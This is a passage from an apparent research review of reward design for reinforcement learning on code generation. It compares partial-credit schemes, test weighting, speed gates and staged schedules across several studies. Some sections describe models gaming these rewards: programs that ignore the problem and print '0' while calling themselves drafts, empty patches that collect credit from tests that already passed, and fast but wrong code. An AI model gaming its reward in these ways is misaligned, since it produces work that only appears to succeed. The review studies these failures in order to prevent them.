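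Partial credit does not always have this effect on code repair. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) uses a reward of 0.5 for repairs that can be executed but do not fully solve the problem. Without this intermediate reward, final accuracy was 0.475, compared with 0.480 for a version that had it, which is a negligible difference. The share of repairs that compiled fell more, from 0.8775 to 0.8425, and compiling is the kind of intermediate success that the 0.5 reward is given for.

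Even a small fixed credit can hurt performance if programs that ignore the problem can earn it. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Lua, a scripting language, using Codeforces problems. One variant earned 0.2 for a program that ran without error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. This variant solved fewer problems than the model trained without the credit, and the gap was especially large on held-out Codeforces problems.

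During training, the reward from partial credit grew faster than the reward from correct programs. The model often introduced its program as a "draft", but the program ignored the problem, for example by printing a fixed "0". The break-even rate, the success rate at which trying to solve the problem gets the same average reward, is 0.2 for such a program when failed attempts crash, compared with 0.8 for brute force under the pass rate. But on a problem where one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the rest crash, printing "0" still gets 20 times the average reward of trying to solve it.

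## Experiments with reweighted, capped and gated partial credit

A program can earn most of the pass rate from easy tests or, in repository repair, from tests that passed before it changed anything. Several methods keep partial credit but change how a program earns it. They give difficult tests more weight, cap the credit at the first failed test, or withhold credit from incorrect programs. Their gains over all-or-nothing training range from none to almost nine points on one benchmark. The largest gain comes from a method that also changed the reward for complete success, so it may not come from the change to partial credit alone.

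### Fixed weights for difficult tests

With weighted tests, the reward is the share of the total weight that a program collects:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_T·s_T) / (w₁ + … + w_T)

Here s_k is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the weight of that test. The correct program E still earns 1. Program D, the brute-force solution, fails only the two tests with large inputs. If each of those counts three times as much as a small test, D earns 8/14, or 0.57, instead of 0.80. If a failed attempt passes nothing, the break-even success rate also falls to 0.57. Lowering that rate to 0.2 would require each large test to count 16 times as much as a small one.

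Xiaomi used weights of this kind to train its reasoning model MiMo (2025). According to Li and colleagues, the scheme groups tests by difficulty and divides the credit among the groups, much as some programming contests give points for subtasks. Xiaomi evaluated it only briefly, as part of a larger training recipe.

Li and colleagues tested a similar scheme on its own. They sorted tests into easy, medium and hard by how often models of varying ability passed them, and weighted the tests accordingly. With these weights, the DeepSeek 7B model, trained with GRPO, scored 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, compared with 40.9% and 55.6% with the plain pass rate, and 40.6% and 57.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. These are single runs, so the small drop from the plain pass rate means little, but the weights did not recover the loss at pass@16 relative to the all-or-nothing reward.

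One possible reason is that fixed weights go out of date. A test that is hard for the model at the start may be easy after a few hundred updates, yet it keeps its high weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that during training on TACO problems, tests with initial success rates between 20% and 80% steadily became easy. Their method, VeRPO, therefore recalculates the weights for every rollout group.

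### Weights that follow the current group

VeRPO starts from the share of programs in the group that pass test j, written ρ_j. (With several turns per problem, every draft counts as a program.) Each program's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. Averaging this over the group and changing the order of the two sums gives the baseline:

group mean = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + w_T·ρ_T

Suppose 95% of the programs pass each of 100 easy tests and 20% pass each of ten hard ones. With equal weights of one point per test, the average program scores 95 points on the easy tests and 2 on the hard ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this cardinality bias and argue that a program then beats the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests than average.

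The size of the baseline does no harm by itself, because the same tests also raise each program's reward. Subtracting the mean from the reward of program i gives

Aᵢ = w₁(s_i1 − ρ₁) + w₂(s_i2 − ρ₂) + … + w_T(s_iT − ρ_T)

where s_ij is 1 if program i passes test j. A test that every program passes adds nothing to any advantage, whatever its weight. An easy test with ρ = 0.95 adds only 0.05 of its weight when a program passes it but subtracts 0.95 of its weight when a program fails it. The trouble comes from programs that fail many easy tests together, often because of a single bug. The combined penalty can then outweigh real progress on a hard test.

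In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a program passes 90 of 100 easy tests and one hard test that only 20% of its group pass. The researchers first weight each test by difficulty alone, using exp(−2ρ_j), where ρ_j is the share of the group that passes test j. This gives 0.15 for an easy test and 0.67 for the hard one. The program passes five fewer easy tests than average, which lowers its advantage by 0.75, and passing the hard test raises it by 0.54. The total is −0.21, so training would make the model less likely to generate the program.

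VeRPO's remedy is to divide each weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N(ρ_j) + δ)

N(ρ_j) is a smoothed count: tests with nearly the same ρ count almost fully, and more distant ones hardly count at all. The constant α is 2, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the 100 easy tests now share the weight of one easy test, or 0.0015 each, and the hard test keeps its weight of 0.67. The program's advantage becomes +0.53.

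VeRPO computes a second advantage from complete success alone. An episode that ends in a correct program earns a reward of 0.95 to the power of the number of turns used, and any other episode earns 0. It subtracts the group mean from this reward too, then adds the result to the advantage from the weighted tests.

In the group of programs A to E, D and E pass the eight small tests, and only E passes the two large ones. With a narrow smoothing width, the small tests have a total weight of 0.45 and the large ones 0.67. D's reward is therefore 0.45 and E's is 1.12, so D's reward falls from 80% of E's to 40%. Before any division by the standard deviation, D's advantage is +0.14, compared with +0.44 under the pass rate. The term for complete success lowers D's advantage by 0.19, to −0.05, and raises E's by 0.76. Adding that term to the plain pass rate would leave D's advantage at +0.25. If the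 group has no program like E, the term contributes nothing, and D's advantage is +0.46.

### Separating the weighting from the reward for complete success

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different combinations of the two parts, allowing it up to four turns per problem. The last column of the table below averages the published pass@1 scores on HumanEval+, the two BigCodeBench sets, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

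| Partial credit | Reward for complete success | Codeforces | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all-or-nothing baseline | 31.61 | 51.5 |
| None | VeRPO's term | 34.68 | 52.5 |
| Pass rate | none | 29.41 | 50.7 |
| Pass rate | VeRPO's term | 35.75 | 53.1 |
| Weighted by difficulty | none | 35.23 | 51.7 |
| Weighted by difficulty | VeRPO's term | 35.11 | 52.0 |
| Difficulty and number of similar tests | none | 37.62 | 53.7 |
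| Difficulty and number of similar tests | VeRPO's term | 40.44 | 55.0 |

The full VeRPO method beats the all-or-nothing baseline by 8.83 points on Codeforces, but about a third of that gain appears without any partial credit. VeRPO's term for complete success, used alone, scores 3.07 points more than the baseline. Unlike the baseline, this term gives less credit to solutions that take more turns, and perhaps also omits the division by the standard deviation. When Wang, Liu and colleagues restored that division in the full method, its Codeforces score fell from 40.44 to 38.05.

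The weighting and the term for complete success contribute about equally to the rest of the gain. Compared with the plain pass rate, adding the term raises the average by 2.4 points, switching to the full weights raises it by 2.9, and doing both raises it by 4.2. On Codeforces, the gains are 6.3, 8.2 and 11.0 points. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains because both changes make program D less attractive. With the weights from the example group held fixed, either change alone lowers D's break-even rate from 0.80 to about 0.4, and both together lower it to 0.22.

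In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, weighting by difficulty alone scores almost the same on average as the all-or-nothing baseline. It scores higher on Codeforces (35.23 against 31.61) but lower on LiveCodeBench and both BigCodeBench sets. The Codeforces result contradicts their written claim that, without the term for complete success, both the pass rate and the difficulty weights do worse than the baseline, especially on harder benchmarks such as Codeforces.

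The two reward terms differ in scale, which makes these rows harder to interpret. In the worked example, a program that passes all 100 easy tests earns 15 under the difficulty weights, while complete success adds at most 0.95. If the training runs used the same weights, partial credit would have been much larger than the complete-success term, which could explain why adding that term changed the Codeforces score by only 0.12 points. Dividing by the number of similar tests also brings the rewards back to around 1, so some of the benefit of that correction may come from restoring the balance between the two terms. A run in which the difficulty weights add up to 1 would show whether scale explains these results.

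Under the all-or-nothing reward, 60% to 70% of the groups were uninformative. VeRPO kept the share below 25% for most of training and reduced it further over time. Rewarding the plain pass rate also reduced the share substantially, but the average score was lower than the baseline's, so having more informative groups cannot explain VeRPO's gain.

Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by 1.26 points when the model had one turn and by 3.12 points when it had four, so some of the advantage in the longer setting may come from scoring each draft separately. The extra calculation takes 0.10 seconds per update, or less than 0.02% of the training time.

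### Stopping at the first failed test

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, change the shape of the reward rather than the weight of each test. They count the number k of tests that a program passes before its first failure and divide it by the total number T:

R = (k/T)²

A correct program earns 1. Squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure makes later tests worth more than earlier ones. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01, while passing the tenth after the other nine adds 0.19. Passing tests after the first failure adds nothing, so the order of the tests affects the reward.

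Program D earns 0.64 if the two large tests come last, because it passes eight tests before it fails, and 0 if a large test comes first. Over all possible orders, it averages 0.12. An efficient solution with a bug that affects only an empty input would earn 0 if that test came first, although it passes the other nine and needs only a small repair. With the tests ordered from smallest to largest input, this reward would therefore rank brute force above the nearly correct solution, by 0.64 to 0, whereas the pass rate ranks the nearly correct solution higher, by 0.9 to 0.8.

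Fu and colleagues say that the reward discourages programs that pass only the early tests. This argument depends on later tests being harder, which the formula does not guarantee. A designer could put the hardest tests first to protect against brute force, but most weak programs would then earn nothing, and the reward would provide little more signal than an all-or-nothing reward.

The experiment used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and groups of eight programs. The training data contained 4,500 contest problems and about 4,200 prompts that each asked the model to improve one of its own earlier programs. Fu and colleagues compared their reward with the all-or-nothing reward and with k/T without the square. The table gives the percentage solved in two sets of recent LiveCodeBench problems, with a single attempt and with up to 16 rounds of revision.

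| Training reward | One attempt, v5 | One attempt, v6 | With revision, v5 | With revision, v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.65 | 55.21 | 71.29 | 62.07 |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22 | 55.36 | 70.55 | 61.43 |
| k/T | 68.23 | 59.86 | 74.03 | 65.07 |
| (k/T)² | 70.40 | 61.57 | 75.97 | 67.82 |

For single attempts, replacing the all-or-nothing reward with k/T added 4.0 and 4.5 points, and squaring that fraction added another 2.2 and 1.7. These gains are much larger than the gaps between the plain pass rate and the all-or-nothing reward, which were about two points in either direction. None of the three rewards has a separate term for complete success, so partial credit accounts for most of the improvement here.

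The comparison is unusual because the all-or-nothing run barely improved on the untrained model with one attempt and fell slightly below it when the model could revise its programs. The training data is a likely cause, since about 44% of the prompts contained a program that had already failed, often with no indication of which test it failed. Fu and colleagues note that successful corrections were rare in those cases, so many groups of eight probably contained no correct program. Partial credit should help most under such conditions. Counting the uninformative groups in each run would test this explanation.

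The other missing comparison is with the ordinary pass rate. Because k/T ignores every test after the first failure, it usually gives incomplete programs less credit than the pass rate does. If the tests are in random order, a program that passes eight of ten receives 0.27 on average under k/T, compared with 0.80 under the pass rate. Part of the benefit may come from this reduction in partial credit. A run with the pass rate on the same data would show how much.

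### Patches that change nothing

In repository repair, the pass rate can reward an agent for leaving the code unchanged. Suppose a project has 48 regression tests, which already pass, and two target tests, which fail until someone fixes the issue. An empty patch earns 48/50, or 0.96. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks three regression tests earns less, at 47/50, or 0.94. The imbalance can be greater in real projects. Xu and colleagues describe a case from the Python library aiohttp in which the unmodified code passes 65 of 66 tests.

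Modest weights cannot correct such an imbalance. If each target test counts three times as much as a regression test, the empty patch still earns 48/54, or 0.89. Xu and colleagues tried fixed difficulty weights from 1 to 3, adapted from MiMo and from Li and colleagues, but training collapsed, as it had with the raw pass rate.

A more direct repair is to score the two kinds of test separately. Xu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the share of target tests passed, f, and the share of regression tests passed, p:

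R = 2fp / (f + p)

The empty patch now earns 0 because f is 0, while the repair that breaks three regression tests earns 0.97. Removing the reward for doing nothing prevented the collapse but did not improve single-attempt results. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model scored 34.45% at pass@1, almost the same as the 34.63% with the all-or-nothing reward.

Their own method, CodeLift, groups tests by their results. If two tests pass on exactly the same patches in the rollout group, they form one test group, because they may be checking the same behaviour. Patches that pass exactly the same tests likewise form one patch group. The difficulty d of a test group is the share of patch groups that fail it, and its weight is

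w = d / (sum of d over all test groups)

A patch earns the weights of the test groups it passes. Tests that every patch passes have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the score even if they aren't labeled as regression tests.

For example, a rollout group might contain an empty patch, a complete repair and a failed attempt that breaks three regression tests and fixes nothing. The other 45 regression tests have no weight. Only the failed attempt fails the three broken tests, so their combined weight is 1/3, and the two target tests share the remaining 2/3. The empty patch earns 0.33, the complete repair 1 and the failed attempt 0. The break-even rate for attempting a repair is therefore 0.33, compared with 0.60 when the reward is the pass rate.

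If no patch in the group is a complete repair, the empty patch still earns more than the failed attempt, so some incentive to do nothing remains, though it was much weaker in practice. When Xu and colleagues scored the same patches with both rewards, the average penalty for breaking tests was 1.08 times the average reward for progress under CodeLift and 3.71 times under the pass rate.

The same rule would also reduce the reward for brute force. Of programs A to E, A, B and C fail every test and count as a single patch group. The small tests have a combined weight of 1/3 and the large ones 2/3, so D earns 0.33 and E earns 1.

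Grouping also corrects for developers writing many tests of one behaviour. Xu and colleagues give an example from the data-analysis library pandas. Three tests check for a deprecation warning, one checks which names the module exposes, and one checks that an existing function still works. Four further tests pass on every patch. One patch adds the warning but fails the other two checks, while another passes those two but lacks the warning. The first patch has the higher pass rate, 7/9 to 6/9, but the second has the higher CodeLift score, 0.625 to 0.375, because the second patch satisfies two of the three behaviours.

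CodeLift's second component assigns credit within a run. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, CodeLift saves the current patch and later scores it with the same weights. The actions leading up to that point receive credit for the saved patch rather than for the final one. If an agent fixes the issue and then breaks the code, only the later edits lose reward.

| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
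|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 34.63 | 50.36 | 16.54 | 34.16 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 51.62 | 16.92 | 32.56 |
| VeRPO, adapted | 34.45 | 49.43 | 19.50 | 36.62 |
| CodeLift, test groups only | 35.83 | 51.37 | 19.88 | 36.69 |
| CodeLift, complete | 38.30 | 55.84 | 20.16 | 36.84 |

(SWE-bench Pro contains harder issues that often need changes to several files. Xu and colleagues used its 266 Python issues.)

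On Verified, the test groups account for 1.20 points of CodeLift's 3.67-point gain at pass@1, and the credit for saved patches accounts for the other 2.47. On Pro, the test groups account for 3.34 points and the credit for saved patches for 0.28. CodeLift has no separate term for complete success, so the 3.34 points are good evidence that a better weighting can help by itself. The 1.20 points on Verified are weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues trained each method only once, and the all-or-nothing model's validation score varied between 30.4% and 35.0% across late checkpoints. Their 95% interval for the complete method's lead on Verified, 2.10 to 5.28 points, reflects only variation between issues, not between training runs.

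The adapted version of VeRPO is also an independent test of that method. It matched or slightly trailed the all-or-nothing reward on Verified and led by 2.96 points on Pro at pass@1. This suggests that VeRPO's original results may not carry over to every kind of coding task. It does not refute them, because repairing a repository differs from solving a contest problem and a competing method's developers ran the test.

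CodeLift increased the share of informative groups from 47.9% to 75.1%, and nearly all of the increase came from the test groups. When Xu and colleagues rescored one set of runs, 48.07% of the groups were informative under the all-or-nothing reward, 74.99% with the test groups, and 75.02% with credit for saved patches as well. The saved patches added almost no informative groups, so they improved the scores on Verified by directing credit to particular edits.

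### Withholding speed credit from wrong programs

Speed is an auxiliary term because a wrong program can be very fast. If correctness and speed each contribute half of the reward, program C could score 0.5, the same as a correct program that gets nothing for speed. A gate that rewards speed only in correct programs, like the one in RLPF, prevents this.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared gated and summed rewards on contest problems. They added larger tests that separate fast solutions from slow ones, and compared each program's running times with those of correct human solutions. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after 10,000 training steps. In these runs, a program counted as fast if it ranked within the fastest 30% of human solutions. The last two columns show the percentage of programs that were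 correct and within the fastest 50% or 30%.

| Reward | Correct | Correct, fastest 50% | Correct, fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with the added tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Single gate: correct and fast | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
| Two gates: correct first, then fast | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 |
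| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both gated rewards roughly doubled the share of programs that were correct and among the fastest 30%, with little change in overall correctness. The summed reward also produced more fast, correct programs than the correctness reward, but it reduced the share of correct programs by 11.1 percentage points. Chambon and colleagues attribute the drop to partial reward for fast but wrong code. The same pattern appeared when they defined speed by time limits on a selection of tests. In that setup, 39.1% of programs were correct with the summed reward, compared with 46.9% with the single gate and 45.7% with the double gate.

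With a single gate, a slow but correct program earns the same reward as a wrong one, while with two gates it earns more than a wrong program but less than a fast, correct one. Program D could fall into this middle category if its two large tests are among the added speed tests, because Chambon and colleagues do not count a timeout on those as an error. Compared with the single gate, the intermediate reward raised correctness by 1.4 points but lowered the score at the 50% threshold by 1.5 points.

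Gating alone does not prevent a loss of correctness. In another run, Chambon and colleagues gave speed credit only to correct programs, but based it directly on average running time. With the added tests, 43.1% of the programs were correct, compared with 46.9% for the correctness reward. A correct program still outscored every wrong one, but the higher reward for very fast programs may have encouraged riskier attempts, as the break-even calculation predicts. Noise in the timings may also have caused the drop.

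Gates also reduce the training signal. With a single gate, 40% to 50% of the rollout groups could be uninformative at the beginning of training, because none of their programs was both correct and fast enough. Chambon and colleagues responded by sampling more programs per problem and using larger batches. Replacing the second gate with a continuous speed score did not help. When a correct program earned between 0 and 1 according to its speed, the score at the 50% threshold was 24.3%, compared with 29.8% for the simple gate. Raising the minimum for a correct program to 0.5 reduced the score further, to 21.4%, and correctness fell from 47.6% to 46.4%.

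## Experiments with reward weights that change during training

The break-even calculation suggests that the right amount of partial credit changes as a model improves. If the policy never solves a problem, partial credit cannot draw it away from working attempts, because there are none. Once one attempt in fifty succeeds, the same credit can outweigh the rare success. A reward schedule changes the weights during training, so designers don't have to use one compromise for the whole run.

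Some methods that sound like reward schedules change the problems or the tests instead of the reward. In the break-even formula, a reward schedule changes the rewards for success, failure and an incomplete program, while an easier task raises the chance of success, so the two kinds of method need separate evidence. *DHRCL* is the most detailed study of a reward schedule, and an earlier section covered its single-turn runs with all-or-nothing and pass-rate rewards.

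### Three stages with different emphases

Wang, Li and Cheng combine four scores, each between 0 and 1. One is the pass rate, and another is 1 for any program that finishes without a crash, a timeout or a memory failure. The syntax score is more lenient than a yes-or-no parsing check. An error-tolerant parser splits the program into statements and blocks, and the score is the share of these, weighted by length, that contain no error. Program A can therefore earn part of the syntax score despite its missing bracket.

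The fourth score is the structural similarity between the program and a verified reference solution. It compares their syntax trees after renaming variables and replacing most constants with placeholders. The score is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-node edits needed to turn one tree into the other and n is the total number of nodes in both. Two 50-node trees that are 30 edits apart score 1 − 30/100 = 0.7.

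Training passes through three stages, each with its own reward:

- Syntax stage: R = pass rate + syntax + g·(running + similarity)
- Execution stage: R = pass rate + running + g·(syntax + similarity)
- Pass and structural stage: R = pass rate + similarity + g·(syntax + running)

The training code recalculates the gating factor g for every batch. In the first stage, g is the batch's average syntax score. In the second, the execution stage, it is the share of programs that run, and in the third it is the average pass rate. Each batch contains eight programs for each of 32 problems, and all 256 programs share one value of g. If half of them run, the execution stage counts syntax and similarity at half weight.

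For a capable model, the gates change the reward less than the names of the stages suggest. Before training, 88.1% of the programs Qwen3-8B wrote on the evaluation benchmarks parsed, and 74.8% ran. If the training problems are similar, g starts near 0.9 in the first stage, so the reward is almost the plain sum of all four scores, and no weight falls much below 0.75 in the second stage. Only the third stage can reduce a weight substantially, because the average pass rate may be much lower.

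Normalisation within each group weakens the gates further. Suppose every program in a group parses but passes no tests, so the programs differ only in whether they run and how similar they are to the reference. In the syntax stage, g multiplies all of these differences, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels g. Gates of 0.1 and 0.9 then give the same advantages. The gate matters only in groups whose programs also differ in syntax score or pass rate.

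### When a stage ends

Wang, Li and Cheng end a stage when the model stops improving on held-out problems, rather than when it reaches a fixed threshold such as 95% valid syntax. A fixed threshold could let a strong model skip a stage at once and hold a weak one in it forever. They evaluate the model every two updates and track the syntax score in the first stage, the share of programs that run in the second and pass@1 in the third. After at least 12 evaluations, they fit a line to the latest eight and test whether its slope is positive, at a significance level of 0.05. If the slope is not significantly positive at two evaluations in a row, training returns to the best checkpoint of the stage and moves to the next stage. In the third stage, the same rule ends training.

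Progress may be continuing even when this test doesn't detect it. With eight points, the fitted rise from the first to the last must be at least about 2.1 times the scatter around the line to count as significant, so slow progress on a noisy measure would fail.

For Qwen3-8B, the median switches came after 140 and 280 updates. For the first stage to last 140 updates, at least every second evaluation from the twelfth onwards must show a significant rise. If the validation score rose about as much as benchmark syntax accuracy did over the whole run, from 88.1% to 92.8%, the average rise across eight evaluations was under half a point, and the scatter would have to stay below about a quarter of a point. But the published description of the training curves mentions fluctuating raw measurements, so other teams may find that the rule ends stages much sooner.

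The method also changes how much weight each token's advantage gets in the update. In the syntax stage, the weight is proportional to the probability the policy gave the token, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. In the execution stage, all tokens count equally. In the last stage, the weight is proportional to one minus the probability, so less probable tokens receive more of the credit or blame. The weights always average 1. For a program of four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, they are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 in the first stage and 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8 in the last.

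### How much the schedule contributes

Each group of rows below varies one part of the method on Qwen3-8B. The scores are pass@1 averaged over six benchmarks and three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 or 0.3. The last column shows how many updates a variant needed to match the final validation score of all-or-nothing training, as a fraction of the updates used in all-or-nothing training.

| Part varied | Variant | Average pass@1 | Updates to target |
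|---|---|---|---|
| Scores included | pass rate only | 48.4 | 0.78 |
| | pass rate and syntax | 49.0 | 0.67 |
| | pass rate and running | 48.8 | 0.69 |
| | pass rate, syntax and running | 49.7 | 0.59 |
| Schedule | fixed weights for all four scores | 49.1 | 0.70 |
| | stages of preset length | 49.6 | 0.58 |
| Token weights | equal throughout | 49.4 | 0.64 |
| | first stage only | 49.8 | 0.56 |
| | last stage only | 49.9 | 0.54 |
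| | first and last stages swapped | 49.2 | 0.68 |
| None | complete method | 50.3 | 0.49 |

Rewarding programs for valid syntax and for running, in addition to their pass rate, raises the average by 1.3 points, and adding similarity raises it by another 0.6. With all four scores included, the schedule scores 1.2 points higher than fixed weights. This difference is nearly six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Switching from fixed weights to preset stages adds 0.5 points, which is only about twice its standard error.

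The remaining 0.7 points are harder to attribute to better timing. The preset runs switched after 160 and 300 updates, only 20 updates later each time than the median trend-based run. That difference seems small for a gain larger than the one from using stages at all. The trend-based runs could each switch at a different time, and they also returned to the best checkpoint at each switch. Wang, Li and Cheng do not say whether the preset runs also returned to the best checkpoint.

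Token weighting makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the reward schedule. With equal token weights, the scheduled reward scores 49.4, which is 0.3 above the fixed-weight run, but the fixed-weight run used token weighting. The weighting rule depends on the stage, so it is unclear which rule applies to a run without stages. A run with fixed reward weights and equal token weights would be needed to measure the schedule's effect. No run put the stages in a different order, so the gain doesn't establish that syntax has to come first.

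### More programs that run, and more wrong answers

The complete method beats all-or-nothing training by 2.4 points on average and by 4.8 on Codeforces problems. Its lead is 2.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 with the 14-billion-parameter one. Improved correctness accounts for the smaller part of the change in outcomes. In the table, "invalid" combines syntax errors, crashes and timeouts.

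| Training | Invalid (%) | Wrong answer (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 57.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 20.1 | 32.0 | 47.9 | 59.9 |
| Pass rate | 18.7 | 32.9 | 48.4 | 59.5 |
| DHRCL | 13.6 | 36.1 | 50.3 | 58.2 |

Compared with all-or-nothing training, the share of invalid programs is 6.5 points lower, the share of correct programs is 2.4 points higher and the share of wrong answers is 4.1 points higher. The gain in correct programs is therefore a little over a third of the drop in invalid ones. Among programs that run to the end, a smaller share is correct than after all-or-nothing training. The programs that used to crash probably belong to harder problems, so this smaller share does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at algorithms. It is also consistent with the weights, which give a program like C more credit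 than one like B in every stage.

The size of the shift is uncertain because the study's figures are inconsistent. In its main results, 77.7% of programs run with all-or-nothing training and 82.7% with DHRCL, but the outcome breakdown implies 79.9% and 86.4%. Based on the main results, invalid programs fall by 5.0 percentage points and wrong answers rise by 2.6, so correct programs rise by about half as much as invalid programs fall.

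### Similarity in the last stage

The last stage fails the ordering condition because similarity is an auxiliary term with full weight. For example, two programs that both parse and run have equal gated terms. If one passes 90% of the tests and has a similarity of 0.7, it earns 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 from the other two terms, while a correct program with a similarity of 0.4 earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. With ten tests, a program that fails one test outscores a correct one whenever its similarity is more than 0.1 higher. The first two stages have the same weakness unless the gate is very small.

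Wang, Li and Cheng do not report how often such inversions occur, but correct programs often differ considerably from the reference. Their average similarity to it was 0.57 after all-or-nothing training and 0.68 after DHRCL. Choosing the final checkpoint by validation pass@1, with similarity used only to break ties, limits the damage but cannot undo the updates made during training.

Similarity can also make brute force less attractive. Suppose the reference uses an efficient algorithm, and the brute-force program D passes 80% of the tests with a similarity of 0.4. An attempt at the reference's algorithm has a similarity of 0.8 if it succeeds and 0.75 if it runs but passes nothing. Ignoring the gated terms, which cancel, D earns 1.2, success earns 1.8 and failure earns 0.75. The break-even success rate is (1.2 − 0.75)/(1.8 − 0.75) = 0.43, compared with 0.80 for the pass rate alone, because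 a failed attempt that resembles the reference keeps most of its similarity credit. This may be why the similarity score raised pass@1 despite the inversions, though it would work against a model that found a different valid algorithm.

### Pass rate first, all-or-nothing reward later

DHRCL keeps the pass rate at full weight to the end, so it does not test whether partial credit should eventually disappear. Li and colleagues tested this by training the DeepSeek 7B model with GRPO, using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 of 768 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest.

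| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing throughout | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Pass rate throughout | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| Pass rate, then all-or-nothing | 40.6 | 57.8 |

The schedule matched the all-or-nothing reward almost exactly, with a difference at pass@16 of 0.2 points, or less than one of the 403 test problems. Switching raised pass@16 by 2.2 points, or about nine problems, compared with rewarding the pass rate throughout. If the loss at 16 attempts is real, it either develops late in training or goes away once partial credit stops. These are single runs, so the recovery could also be noise.

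*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more striking result. It introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming tasks, some of which use a small language that the researchers invented, based on the puzzle game Manufactoria. A program in this language describes a factory that reads a robot's strip of coloured tape, removes colours from the front, adds colours to the end, and then accepts or rejects the robot. In the HAS family of tasks, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given colour pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

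The untrained model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Training with all-or-nothing rewards made no progress because no group of attempts provided a learning signal. Training on the test pass rate improved the average reward for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs correct. This may be because a factory that rejects everything passes every test whose right answer is rejection.

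Sun and colleagues then trained the model from the pass-rate phase further with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were correct. The success rate then jumped, and the trained model solved nearly all the problems. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model made a similar jump on the same family of problems.

Such a small start can be enough. Each step used 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. Even if only 0.01% of them were correct, 450 steps would contain about 35 correct programs. Each would usually be the only correct program in its group and would have a GRPO advantage of 3.87. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the break-even rate is zero, so no safe incomplete program competes with them. Under the pass-rate reward, the same rare successes would have had to outweigh many incomplete programs with positive advantages.

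### Whether a start near zero explains the difference

The other DELTA tasks help to show when a warm-up phase on the pass rate is useful.

| Task family | Success before training | All-or-nothing from the start | With a pass-rate phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAS | none in 128 attempts | no progress | nearly all solved after the switch |
| REGEX | low but above zero | slow, with setbacks | faster and steadier |
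| PREPEND | none | not reported | no correct programs |
| Bouncing-ball simulation | above zero on some problems | jump to about 70% after 200 steps | not tested |

(REGEX asks for factories that accept tapes matching a repeating pattern, and PREPEND is a harder Manufactoria family. The simulation task asks for a program that computes where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon.)

A pass-rate warm-up can help even when the model's success rate is above zero, as it did on REGEX. It helps only if raising the pass rate leads towards correct programs, which doesn't always happen when the model starts with no successes. On PREPEND, the pass rate rose slightly and levelled off without producing a correct program, so a switch to the all-or-nothing reward would have had nothing to reinforce. Where the model already succeeds occasionally, as in the simulation task, the all-or-nothing reward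 can be enough by itself.

Li and colleagues do not report how often their model succeeded before training, but its success rate was clearly not near zero on most problems. With either reward, the trained model solved about three quarters of the training problems. When a model can already solve most problems some of the time, a warm-up can save time but can make few more problems solvable, which largely explains why the average did not change.

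A start near zero doesn't fully explain the result, because about 22% of the problems stayed unsolved under both rewards. If it were all that mattered, the model should have solved some of those problems with the two-stage reward. No breakdown by problem exists for the two-stage run. In the run that used the pass rate throughout, the numbers of problems gained and lost were roughly equal, as described earlier.

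The similarity of the training problems probably matters too. All 742 HAS training problems require the same kind of factory with a different pattern, so the model can apply what it learns from one success to the rest. In about 550 steps, the model made over 400,000 attempts at what is essentially a single task. Unsolved contest problems may each need an entirely different algorithm, and Li and colleagues' model made about 220 attempts at each problem over its whole run. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that in a large mixed collection, the model returns to any one hard problem too rarely for such a jump to occur.

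A direct test would apply the two-stage reward only to problems that the model never solves at first, once with unrelated contest problems and once with many variants of a few contest problems. If the warm-up worked only on the variants, the low starting rate would not be the main cause. Until someone runs this test, the DELTA result supports a pass-rate phase for narrow families of very hard tasks, and the contest result gives no reason to add one to ordinary mixed training.

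The timing of the switch may also matter, since the best moment depends on when correct programs first appear. Both studies used a switching point set in advance. A rule based on success rates could instead remove partial credit from each problem as soon as a few of its programs pass, which would follow the break-even calculation more closely than switching all problems at once.

### All-or-nothing reward first

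SecureCodeRL's experiments appear to favour the opposite order. The pilot study by Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model with PPO, starting from a version that had already had supervised training. They tested each variant on 20 prompts, with these results:

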